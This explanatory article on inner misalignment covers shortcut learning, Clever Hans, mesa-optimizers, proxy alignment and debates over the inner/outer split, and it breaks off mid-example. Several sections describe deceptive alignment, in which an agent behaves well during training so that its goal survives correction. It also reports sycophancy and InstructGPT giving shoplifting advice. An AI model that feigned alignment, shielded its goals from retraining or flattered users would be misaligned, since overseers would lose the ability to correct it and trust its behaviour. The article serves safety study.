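# Inner misalignment and spurious correlations: how a trained model can learn something other than what was intended

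## Training data, training objectives and distribution shift

Machine learning produces a computer program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of having someone write out the rules. Fitting only rewards answers that score well, so the model can succeed by following a rule its makers didn't intend, and nobody may notice until the model is used in situations unlike its examples. AI safety researchers use the term inner misalignment for the gap this can leave between what training rewarded and what the model pursues.

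### Clever Hans

In 1904, crowds came to a Berlin courtyard to watch a horse named Hans answer arithmetic questions. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a school counting machine and a number chart, and rewarded him with bread and carrots. Hans answered mostly by tapping a forefoot. He seemed able to add, multiply, spell, read the calendar and name musical notes. That September, a commission examined him for tricks and reported that even the closest watching had revealed no movement that could serve as a signal.

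In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the tests that settled whether Hans, a horse, could read numbers and add. He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. To test reading, he held up number cards so that only the horse could see them. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not know it, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner did. To test addition, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that neither man could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the answers.

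Tests with blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered 6% of questions correctly in the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% in the 56 trials where he could. Pfungst then watched the questioners. After setting a problem, they bent forward slightly to look at the hoof, which prompted Hans to start tapping. When the count reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and Hans stopped. These movements were involuntary and so small that onlookers missed them. Pfungst then made them on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent until he had counted 20, and got 20 taps. Hans also began tapping when someone stooped to write a note without having asked a question.

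Pfungst called the horse's habit of following signals "an unintentional by-product of an unsuccessful attempt at real education". Von Osten knew the answers during the lessons, so the horse could earn carrots as reliably by following his head movements as by counting.

Carl Stumpf, a psychologist who took part in the investigation, recounts in a supplement to Pfungst's book that Hans began to solve problems he had not practised, and that von Osten took this as proof that the horse had grasped the meaning of number. But von Osten also knew the answers to the new problems he asked.

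### Training as selection

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and each setting of those numbers gives a different rule for turning inputs into outputs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) writes such a rule as $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ is one setting of the numbers. The designers supply a dataset $D_{train}$ and a scoring function $s(f_\theta, D_{train})$, which measures how well the rule does on that dataset. Training looks for a $\theta$ with a good score. Engineers call the score a loss when it measures error and they want it small, and a reward when it measures success and they want it large.

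*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as gradually tweaking the parameters. The procedure typically starts from random parameter values, tries the current rule on some examples, works out which small changes would have improved the score, makes them, and repeats. It doesn't compare all the candidate rules, but "selection" is still a fair word for it, because rules that score badly give way to rules that score better. In the usual set-up, the score depends only on the outputs, not on how the rule arrived at them.

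Two settings of a model's parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can score equally well on the training data and give different answers elsewhere. According to Shah and colleagues, which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and on the model's inductive biases, meaning the tendency of its architecture and training method to produce some rules rather than others that fit equally well.

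A feature is something in the input that a rule responds to, such as the outline of an animal in a photograph or the length of an article. In deep learning, the method behind most current AI, the designers do not list the features in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image model whose first layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Training produces these features through the same weight adjustments that improve the model's score, so the people who built a model may not know which features it relies on.

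Kinds of training differ mainly in where the score comes from. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with the right answer, called a label. A photograph might have the label "cow", for instance. The score measures how much the model's answers differ from the labels.

In reinforcement learning, the model, usually called an agent, takes actions in an environment such as a game and receives rewards or penalties. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The agent's behaviour partly determines which situations it encounters during training.

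Language models are first pretrained on a very large amount of text, usually to predict the next word. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a narrower task, either on worked examples, as in supervised learning, or with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that pass an automated check. Fine-tuning therefore starts from a model that already has features learned in pretraining.

### Held-out tests and distribution shift

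Training data come from particular sources, such as cameras, websites, game levels or annotators. The training distribution is the whole range of examples those sources would produce, together with how often each would occur, and the dataset is a sample from it. Before training, engineers normally set aside a random part of the sample as a held-out test set. This is used to detect overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training examples and fails on new ones of the same sort.

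Deployment is the use of the finished model for its real purpose, and there the inputs may come from somewhere else. Any such difference between the situations in training and those in use is a distribution shift. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, a preprint on the automatic detection of fake news, writes the error rate that matters as

$$R_{dep}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(d,y)\sim P_{dep}}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(d)\neq y]\big]$$

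Here $d$ is a document, $y$ its true label, and $P_{dep}$ the distribution of documents the classifier will be used on. The bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the whole expression is the share of documents that the rule $f$ will get wrong. A held-out set estimates the same quantity with the dataset's own distribution, $P_{bench}$, in place of $P_{dep}$. A larger held-out set makes the estimate more precise, but it still estimates the error rate under $P_{bench}$.

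Suppose an incidental feature matches the label in 99% of the examples from a source, and a rule predicts the label from that feature alone. The rule will score about 99% on both the training data and the held-out data, because a random split puts the same association in both. If the feature is unrelated to the label in deployment, and the two possible labels are equally common there, the rule will be right only half the time, a drop that can't be predicted from either of the earlier scores.

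*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) were each enough to solve the task. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, which showed that it had relied on position. Test data that differ systematically from the training data, as the rearranged pictures did, are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

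The corpus that Verma examined has the same defect at full scale. It contains 21,417 genuine articles from one newswire, Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so publisher and truthfulness are perfectly correlated. A classifier that saw only each article's subject tag got a perfect score, because the two classes have no tags in common. Verma removed the tags, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, which in a naive split had put 19% of the test documents into the training set as well. The held-out F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.9935 to 0.9814. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of articles labeled fake that really are fake with the share of all fakes that the classifier identifies. The remaining signal was house style, which was spread across so many words that F1 was still 0.926 after the 1,000 most heavily weighted words were deleted.

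Verma then tested three classifiers trained on this corpus on a separate benchmark of political claims, with truth ratings from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Given one false and one true claim at random, they rated the false one as more likely fake 54% to 57% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Some of the failure may come from the change of format, since the classifiers had trained on whole articles and the benchmark consists of short claims. A milder test used articles from the same corpus on different topics. F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067, but Verma attributes most of that fall to a different proportion of fakes in the test data and a decision threshold that no longer suited it. With the old proportion restored, F1 was 0.9427. A drop under distribution shift is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut until researchers have checked what else changed.

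Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, studied an Urdu news corpus in which article length is a spurious cue to whether an article is fake. The fake articles average 117 words and the real ones 35. A language model fine-tuned on 80% of the corpus and tested on the other 20% reached an F1 of 0.929, but Haroon points out that this split masks the problem because both parts contain the same difference in length. A model fine-tuned on the whole corpus was then tested on a second corpus, half of it real news, in which both real and fake articles run to roughly 160 or 170 words. It labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake, so barely half of its labels can have been correct. The two corpora also differ in subject matter, but a model that had learned to label long articles fake would produce this pattern.

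Test data from another source helps only if that source lacks the shortcut. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that question-answering datasets earlier researchers had used as out-of-distribution (OOD) tests contained the same kinds of shortcut as the training data. Pfungst had a similar problem when he tested the horse Hans with blinders. The first pair were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials he could not tell whether Hans had looked around them. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those doubtful trials. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which Hans could not see, which made it seem that Hans did not need his eyes to answer.

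General-purpose AI systems often do well in tests before release but worse in real conditions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". The causes it lists include outdated tests, tests that cover too narrow a range of tasks, and test questions that appeared in the training data. The same gap can also arise when a model learns a shortcut that works on both the training and test data but not in real conditions.

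### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

A model may also fail because its designers scored the wrong thing. To separate this from failures that occur even when the score is right, Ortega and colleagues distinguish three objectives, a scheme that Shah and colleagues also use. The ideal objective is the behaviour the designers want. The design objective is what they actually use to build the system, which for a trained model is the scoring function. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does.

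Rudner and Toner illustrate all three objectives with compulsory staff training. Management wants employees to understand some topic, which is the ideal objective. It writes down a requirement that everyone attend a session once a year, which is the design objective. Employees attend but mostly ignore the session, and this behaviour shows the revealed objective. They have fully met the requirement, so the fault lies in the requirement itself, which was a poor stand-in for understanding.

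Now suppose the company uses a better measure. It mixes mock fraudulent e-mails into employees' ordinary mail and marks employees on whether they report the frauds and leave the rest alone. But the contractor who writes the mock frauds puts the same footer on all of them, and the staff learn to look for the footer. They score perfectly all year, until a real fraudster writes without the footer and nobody reports it. Every mark in the drills was correct and matched what management wanted, and by the same standard the staff fail on the real fraud. Shah and colleagues describe outer misalignment as a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, as with the attendance rule, and inner misalignment as a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives, as with the footer.

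The revealed objective is the hardest of the three to identify. During the drills, "report frauds" and "report messages with this footer" describe the employees' behaviour equally well, so a manager who has only the drill results cannot tell which one they are following. Rudner and Toner look for the revealed objective in behaviour after deployment. Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting, so by their definition a model can have several revealed objectives in training and only some of them later. Their definition depends only on whether the model's behaviour amounts to doing some task well, and does not require the model to represent that task as a goal or to want to pursue it.

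## What inner misalignment means

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) first defined inner alignment, more narrowly than Shah and colleagues do. Its definition covers only trained models that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective they explicitly represent. A program that plays chess by comparing the positions its moves lead to is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either, because training searches for parameters that give a low error, while the finished network only computes an answer.

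### Base objective and mesa-objective

Training is also an optimizer, since it searches through possible parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. Training may produce a model that runs a search of its own. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is their opposite of "meta", for one level below), and the objective it searches with is its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever the selected parameters happen to encode. A mesa-optimizer is the whole trained network, not a second agent inside it.

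The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the intended goal.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate inner misalignment with evolution, which selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of their genes. Unlike plants, which carry out fixed routines that evolution selected, humans plan for things like food, company and comfort, so some decide not to have children. The paper presents this only as an analogy that won't survive close scrutiny.

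If we assume that a mesa-optimizer always finds the best policy by its own objective (a policy being a rule for what to do in each situation), then two lines describe how the objectives are related:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{base}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where}$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{mesa}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

The second line describes the model, whose parameters $\theta$ fix a mesa-objective $O_{mesa}$ and which follows the policy $\pi_\theta$ that does best by that objective. The first line describes training, which picks the parameters $\theta^*$ whose policy does best by the base objective $O_{base}$. Since $O_{mesa}$ does not appear in the first line, the mesa-objective affects the choice of parameters only through the policy it produces. Even very different mesa-objectives get the same score if they lead to the same actions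 in training.

Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching something red. The same moves maximize both objectives in every training maze, but not in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. An agent that still goes to the doors in the new maze is robustly aligned, meaning that its mesa-objective matches the base objective across distributions. An agent that goes to the red objects is pseudo-aligned, because its mesa-objective matched the base objective only on the training data. Being a door is the core feature and redness is the shortcut feature, as they would be for a classifier.

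### The broad definition

Two models can behave alike even if only one of them runs a search, so behaviour alone can't show whether the narrow definition applies. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, the objective a perfect observer would infer from the system's actions. Everything has a behavioural objective in this sense, including a bottle cap, whose objective is just to behave as it does.

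The broad definition, which Shah and colleagues use, compares the design objective with the revealed objective and requires no internal search. The network that told stars from moons by their position shows how the two definitions differ. If it computed its answer without an internal search, it had no mesa-objective and so could not be inner misaligned under the narrow definition. Under the broad definition it was misaligned, because its revealed objective was to sort pictures by position, which no longer matched the design objective when the researchers moved the shapes.

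Researchers use the term "inner misalignment" in different ways. According to *Inner Alignment*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss these problems, some use it as a synonym for goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Others count goal misgeneralization as only one type of inner misalignment.

Some definitions fall in between. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) defines a model's goals as internal representations of features of outcomes that strongly correlate with the model's estimates of how good those outcomes are. Under this definition, a model that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned.

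Jan Leike, in *What is inner alignment?*, looks for a reward function that the model has learned implicitly. His toy example is a network that plays many games in which it chooses between levers. Pulling a lever returns a list of numbers $o$ instead of a payout. The real reward is $r = f(o)$, where $f$ is the same in every game. Training uses $f$ to score the network but never shows it $f$, so the network has to approximate $f$ in its weights to do well in a new game. If later games produce lists unlike those in training, the approximation may be badly wrong. The network will then pursue the wrong reward, and its designers may not be able to find or read the approximation.

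### Proxies in a cleaning robot

Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways in which a mesa-optimizer could be pseudo-aligned, using imaginary cleaning robots for most of their examples. One robot's mesa-objective is to maximize the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans floors, so the robot scores well in training. In deployment, it gets a way to scatter the dust back onto the floor, and it does so to sweep again. They call this side-effect alignment, because a clean floor was a side effect of what the robot pursued.

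Another robot maximizes the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, so the robot cleans the floor as a means to that goal. The paper calls this instrumental alignment. In deployment, the robot finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

Both robots are examples of proxy alignment. The paper states a general condition for it using a causal graph, which has a node for each attribute of the task and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the training distribution, some node $X$ must be an ancestor of both $O_{mesa}$ and $O_{base}$, and both must increase with $X$. A node counts as its own ancestor here. If $X$ is $O_{mesa}$, pursuing the mesa-objective directly raises the base objective, as with the sweeping robot. If $X$ is $O_{base}$, pursuing the base objective raises the mesa-objective, as with the dust collector.

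$X$ can also be a third thing. Suppose a robot's mesa-objective is to keep its motor warm. Running the vacuum over a dirty floor both warms the motor and cleans the floor, though neither effect causes the other. The robot cleans well until it finds that pressing the nozzle against a wall warms the motor faster.

In this last case, $X$ acts like a confounder in a dataset, because it makes two quantities correlate that needn't. The arrows only have to hold in the training distribution, so the correlation between the objectives can fail in deployment. The model may find a way to achieve its mesa-objective without $X$, such as by using the soil or the wall. Or $X$ may stop producing a good score on the base objective, as when sweeping alternates with scattering dust.

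A mesa-optimizer is also more likely than a classifier to come across such a failure. A classifier that relies on a shortcut goes wrong when someone gives it an input on which the shortcut fails. The sweeping robot searches for actions that increase its count, and scattering the dust is one of them, so its own search can lead it to situations where the correlation no longer holds.

Other forms of pseudo-alignment don't fit the graph so well. In approximate alignment, the mesa-objective is nearly the same function as the base objective but contains errors, perhaps because the network can't represent the base objective exactly. A cleaning robot might learn a slightly crude version of its trainers' rule for scoring a room and so leave an unusual stain alone, even though no separate quantity has replaced cleanliness as its objective.

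In suboptimality alignment, the model behaves well because of a defect in its reasoning. The paper's example is a robot whose mesa-objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well as long as it wrongly represents the dirt it cleans up as destroyed. The defect can also be inexperience. If a simple way of achieving the mesa-objective happens to please the trainers and a complicated way does not, a model that has only found the simple way will look aligned. After running for longer, it may find the complicated way and stop behaving well, even with no distribution shift from outside.

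### Deceptive alignment

A mesa-optimizer might also learn what the base objective is and pursue it only while training can still change the model. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment in 2019 and described it as hypothetical. In their example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 3×3 grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible. The agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many runs as possible. Only the first two of the five runs are training, and the mesa-objective can't change after that. If the agent makes a suboptimal move in training, its mesa-objective becomes the base objective from the next run on. They assume that the agent knows all this.

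If the agent goes to B in the first run, training corrects it and it goes to A in the other four, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A and then B, it again reaches B only once. But if it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its mesa-objective and can go to B in all three remaining runs. The best plan by its own objective is therefore A, A, B, B, B. Each additional run after training makes waiting more worthwhile, because an agent that waits can go to B in that run too.

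For this to happen, the mesa-objective must extend across parameter updates. An agent that cared only about the current run would go to B at once, and training would correct it. The agent must also understand, to some degree, that training is selecting it by a particular objective and what that objective is. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to go away, because otherwise it would gain nothing by waiting.

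Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. They find it unclear when training would favour an objective that extends across updates, but suggest that the most plausible case is a task where actions in one run have lasting effects on later runs. Knowledge of the training process seems easier for a model to acquire. For instance, a model that forecasts technology stocks might learn about its own situation from data about current AI systems.

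The causal graph fits deceptive alignment, which the paper classes as a form of instrumental alignment. Doing well on the base objective raises the mesa-objective by preventing modification, and this link breaks once training ends. But deceptive alignment is more than a spurious correlation. In the maze example, doors and redness go together because of how someone built the mazes, and adding blue doors would separate them. In the grid example, the agent behaves well because it has a model of the training process. Training on more grids needn't expose its objective, because it can work out what the base objective requires on each grid and do that. A test would have to put the agent in a situation where it expected no modification to follow.

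Training may also largely stop changing the mesa-objective, because if the agent cooperates fully with training, that objective makes almost no difference to its outputs. The paper contrasts this with internalization, where training adjusts the mesa-objective until it robustly matches the base objective. In both cases the model contains accurate information about the base objective, but a deceptive model uses that information only to predict what training will reward.

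### Cases near the boundary

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns the lamp on, and the base objective rewards only the light. An agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamp light both press the button as often as they can. They point out that the environment contains enough information to tell these objectives apart, since the reward arrives after the delay and so must come from the lamp. But training can't use this information to choose between the two agents, because it selects them by their behavior, which is the same. If training produces the button presser, that is a case of inner misalignment, since the designers rewarded the right thing. The designers could have prevented it by including a situation in which the button was disconnected.

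Failures are harder to classify when people supply the rewards. InstructGPT was a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. GPT-3, the model it was built from, had responded to the same prompt with a list of similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's answer may be a case of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that the fine-tuning included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" scored as well as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful".

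But InstructGPT's developers had told the labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. Labelers who followed that instruction might have preferred the advice on theft. If so, the model learned what training rewarded, and the fault was in the rewards. One of the developers later wrote to Shah and colleagues with a guess that the rewards for such answers were quite noisy, with some labelers preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues leave open whether the rewards were at fault.

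Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them, can result from either inner or outer misalignment. Suppose that in each of 1,000 training examples a user states an opinion and a rater chooses between an answer that agrees and one that disagrees. The user is right in 970 of them. If the raters always choose the true answer, the rule "say what is true" matches all 1,000 ratings and the rule "agree with the user" matches 970. A model that learns to agree has then learned a rule that scores worse than telling the truth, which is inner misalignment. If the raters instead choose the agreeable answer in 20 of the 30 cases where the user is wrong, truth matches 980 ratings and agreement matches 990. A model that learns to agree has then learned the rule that scores best, which is outer misalignment. Both models might flatter a mistaken user in the same words, so a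 developer would have to check the ratings to tell which kind of misalignment was responsible.

The two faults can also combine. If only 10 of the 30 cases have mistaken ratings, telling the truth still scores higher than agreeing, 990 to 980, but its lead falls from 30 to 10. If the model learns to agree anyway, both the ratings and the way it generalized may have contributed.

One of Ngo's two tests for cases like these is to score the model's behaviour in the new situation with the original reward function. Competent but undesirable behaviour is outer misalignment if it gets a high reward and inner misalignment if it gets a low one. As Ngo says, this works badly when the new situation is very unlike training, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it. For InstructGPT, it is unclear what the labelers would have rewarded even during training.

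Ngo's other test is based on what caused the behaviour, and in particular how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent it. If correcting the 20 mistaken ratings and retraining removed the sycophancy, the failure would be mainly outer. If the model kept agreeing after many such corrections, a strong inductive bias would be the better explanation, and the failure would be mainly inner. The distinction is a matter of degree, since rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a model does.

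### The dispute over the division

One could object that every inner failure can also be described as an outer failure. The designers of the red-door mazes specified the reward correctly, but they failed to specify a set of mazes that would produce the agent they wanted. A commenter on *A misalignment taxonomy*, a 2026 forum post that sorts alignment failures by their causes, argued that any failure to generalize can be construed as a failure to specify. To keep the two distinct, the commenter proposed defining outer misalignment as a mismatch between the objective and the designers' intention, and inner misalignment as a mismatch between the AI and the objective. Under these definitions, it doesn't matter who should have foreseen the blue doors. The reward function gives an agent nothing for reaching a red object that isn't a door, so an agent that keeps going to such objects is inner misaligned.

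That reply works when the reward function is a program that anyone can run on the new case. When human judgement supplies the reward, the new case may have no settled reward. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, another forum post, recommends first stating which duties belong to the reward function and which to the training process. Its example is an AI that must not kidnap anyone. If the AI has general abilities, people may feel that the designers should have covered kidnapping in the reward function. They expect a narrow AI to learn not to kidnap without being told, so they would blame its failure on training.

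Evan Hubinger later suggested calling an objective outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. Under this definition, any failure that comes from limited data counts as inner misalignment. Alex Turner objects that the definition is unclear for reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions determine which data it gets. For example, an agent that likes candy and avoids dentists never collects any rewards at the dentist's, so it isn't obvious what unlimited data would mean for it.

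Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) rejects the division as a plan for building safe AI. Under that plan, developers would write an objective that captures what people want, train the AI with it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner thinks this makes the work harder than it needs to be.

Suppose designers want an AI that makes diamonds, and their objective scores each of its plans by how many diamonds an expert expects the plan to produce. An AI perfectly aligned with that objective cares about the expert's estimates, so it has a reason to look for plans that the expert overrates. The designers then have to make the expert impossible to fool. Turner is 95% confident that with objectives of this sort, some inputs will always score higher than they should. He would rather train an AI that cares about diamonds.

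Turner also argues that the training objective doesn't have to express the goal. He compares the objective to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. Turner adds that human values didn't come from inner alignment either. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximizing the reward signals in his brain, even though those signals helped form his loyalty. Turner counts this as modest evidence against the division, about one bit, which would double the odds against it.

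Hubinger has conceded part of this. In a passage that Turner quotes, he says that the biggest mistake in the terminology was to assume that developers would first look for an aligned loss function and then aim for a model that optimizes it. But he also defends a weaker version of the view, which Turner sets out in a dialogue that Hubinger accepted as a reasonable account. In the dialogue, a trainer watches an agent in a maze through one-way glass and rewards it when it seems to have reached a gold coin. A fake display in the window could fool the trainer, but this does no harm if the agent has come to care about gold coins and has no wish to fake anything. Hubinger worries that such loose rewards leave other outcomes possible. He expects that in practice the trainer would need further rewards to rule out an agent that also goes for silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception.

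Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, keeps more of the vocabulary. In an interview that Turner quotes, he says that nobody can look at a system and point to the outer part and the inner part, but he still uses the terms, mostly to describe the steps of a strategy like the one Turner criticizes. In comments on a draft of Turner's essay, he added that the reward doesn't have to capture human wishes exactly, as long as the AI can't predict where the two diverge in the situations it could reach.

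Leike thinks inner alignment problems reduce to problems outer alignment already has to solve. If the developers have a reward function they trust in new situations, they can retrain the model on them. To do this they need reliable evaluation and a way to detect distribution shift. Where mistakes could do serious harm, they also need to keep the model out of unsafe states until they have updated it. This would fix the red-door agent if someone noticed the blue doors in time. The approach is much less reassuring for a deceptive model, which would do well on the evaluations and try to get through retraining with its goal unchanged.

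Turner's criticism is strongest when applied to inner alignment as a goal. A model that cared only about its training score would have no inner misalignment, and it would exploit every flaw in that score. The soldier's case also shows that departing from a reward signal needn't be bad. Ngo's definition allows for this by counting competent, low-reward behaviour as inner misalignment only if it is undesirable. But Turner's view leaves open what a model has learned from its rewards. He says that the main difficulty is controlling how an AI generalizes from them, and an agent that learned redness instead of doors is a problem on his view too.

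### What a spurious correlation can explain

*A misalignment taxonomy* divides inner misalignment into five kinds by cause. One is perfect-correlate misalignment, in which a spurious correlation shapes the model's goal. The model's understanding of its goal comes to depend on something that merely accompanied the objective throughout training. For example, an AI might pursue the output of one particular Python file that computes the reward, instead of what the reward function was meant to judge. The two never differ in training, so the AI looks perfectly aligned there without needing to deceive anyone, but it is misaligned when conditions change. The post expresses hope that inductive biases will steer models away from such correlates, but says there is no rigorous way to prove this.

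Proxy alignment also fits this description, so the account covers the sweeping robot and the dust collector. It also covers much of overfit misalignment, in which a model's capabilities carry over to new conditions but its goals do not. According to the post, more training examples, among other things, should fix overfit misalignment. But if the model has learned a perfect correlate of the objective, more examples of the same sort would not help, and the designers would need examples in which the correlate and the objective differ.

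Spurious correlations don't explain three kinds of inner misalignment. In underfit misalignment, the model already departs from the objective on the training distribution, and no one notices. In approximate alignment, the network can't represent the objective accurately. A larger network may help with both. In gradient misalignment, a bias in the training updates pushes the model towards a different goal. Correlation only partly explains suboptimality alignment. The robot whose goal was to reduce the amount of stuff in the world relied on a link between cleaning and destroying, but that link existed only in its mistaken beliefs, so a designer could not find it by examining the training data.

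The remaining kind, precocious misalignment, resembles deceptive alignment. Partway through training, a model that already cares about something beyond training recognizes that it is misaligned and protects its goal from correction. The goal may have started as a proxy that the model learned early on from a spurious correlation, but that doesn't explain why the goal survives further training. New examples that broke the correlation would correct an ordinary proxy, but this model could answer them correctly and keep its goal.

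## How confounded data reward the wrong feature

A feature can predict the label in a dataset because of what the label means, or only because of how the examples were collected. Cows have much the same shape wherever they are photographed, but how often they appear in front of grass depends on where people take the pictures. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a network trained on photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. The network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach.

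### Where a spurious correlation comes from

A correlation between a feature and a label is spurious when it comes from something the intended rule doesn't depend on. The source may be a confounder, a third factor that affects both. For example, a hospital that admits very sick patients will see more pneumonia than others, and its X-ray machines will give its images a particular look. Neither the look nor the pneumonia causes the other, but each predicts the other in a dataset that pools several hospitals.

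How the data were selected can also create the link. Many cows stand in barns or on roads, but if people mostly share pictures of cows on grass, a dataset of shared pictures will contain few cows in other places. Because the animal and the background both affect whether a picture is included, they can be correlated in the dataset even if they are unrelated in the world.

The correlation may also be an artefact of how people recorded each example. A doctor may lay a ruler beside a mole before photographing it because they suspect it is cancerous. The head movements that Hans the horse followed were an artefact of this kind, since his reaching the right count caused them.

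How a correlation arose determines when it will fail. The look of an X-ray stops predicting pneumonia at a new hospital, or at the old one if it starts to admit different patients. The ruler stops predicting cancer when patients photograph their own moles at home.

### The invariance criterion

Developers rarely know the causal history of every feature. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest a criterion that they can check from data, provided the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, countries or years. A feature's relation to the label should be the same in all of them. Let $X^e$ be the inputs in environment $e$, $Y^e$ the labels, and $\Phi$ a function that extracts features from an input. The features are invariant if, for every value $h$ that occurs in both environments,

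$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

When the labels are 0 and 1, this means an image with features $h$ is equally likely to have the label 1 wherever it came from. Engineers often pool and shuffle the data from all their sources before splitting off a test set, which destroys the information they would need to check whether this holds and hides which correlations varied from source to source.

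An example in the same paper shows why ordinary training can favour a feature that fails the criterion. The cause $X_1$ is random with variance $\sigma^2$. The target $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best multiplier for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments. The best multiplier for $X_2$ alone is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac{1}{2})$, which is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. So only $X_1$ is invariant, though the multiplier for $X_2$ changes little.

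Training still produces a model that relies mostly on $X_2$, because $X_2$ carries much less noise. In the first environment, a model that uses only $X_1$ has a mean squared error of 10. A model that uses both has an error of 0.91, with a weight of 0.91 on $X_2$ and 0.09 on $X_1$. If something later fixes $X_2$ at a million regardless of $Y$, the model that uses only $X_1$ predicts as well as before, but the one that uses both is wrong by about 900,000.

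A model that ignores its input is invariant without being useful, so Arjovsky and colleagues look for rules that are both invariant and accurate. They state that if environments can differ in any way that doesn't change how $Y$ depends on its causes, the rule with the lowest worst-case error uses only the direct causes of $Y$.

That result doesn't apply straightforwardly to diagnosis, where the disease usually causes the core feature, as pneumonia causes the shadows on an X-ray. The paper discusses this in a closing dialogue between two students. If people label pictures by looking at them, the picture causes the label, and the relation should be fairly stable. If the label comes from elsewhere, such as a biopsy of the patient, the relation is more likely to change between environments.

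Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on the intended task. Pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors treat it by inserting a chest tube. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warn that a network trained to detect pneumothorax may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see. In an emergency department, that network could miss untreated patients. But if a researcher were searching an archive for treated patients, the tube would be the core feature.

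The tube could also pass a test of invariance across many hospitals, because doctors in all of them use it for the same purpose. A developer who compared only hospitals wouldn't discover that the correlation doesn't hold across untreated and treated patients.

### A ruler in the photograph

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, 500 malignant and 500 benign, all correctly labeled. A ruler appears in 95% of the malignant photographs and 5% of the benign ones. Classifying by the core feature, lesion shape, gives the right answer for 85% of the lesions in each class.

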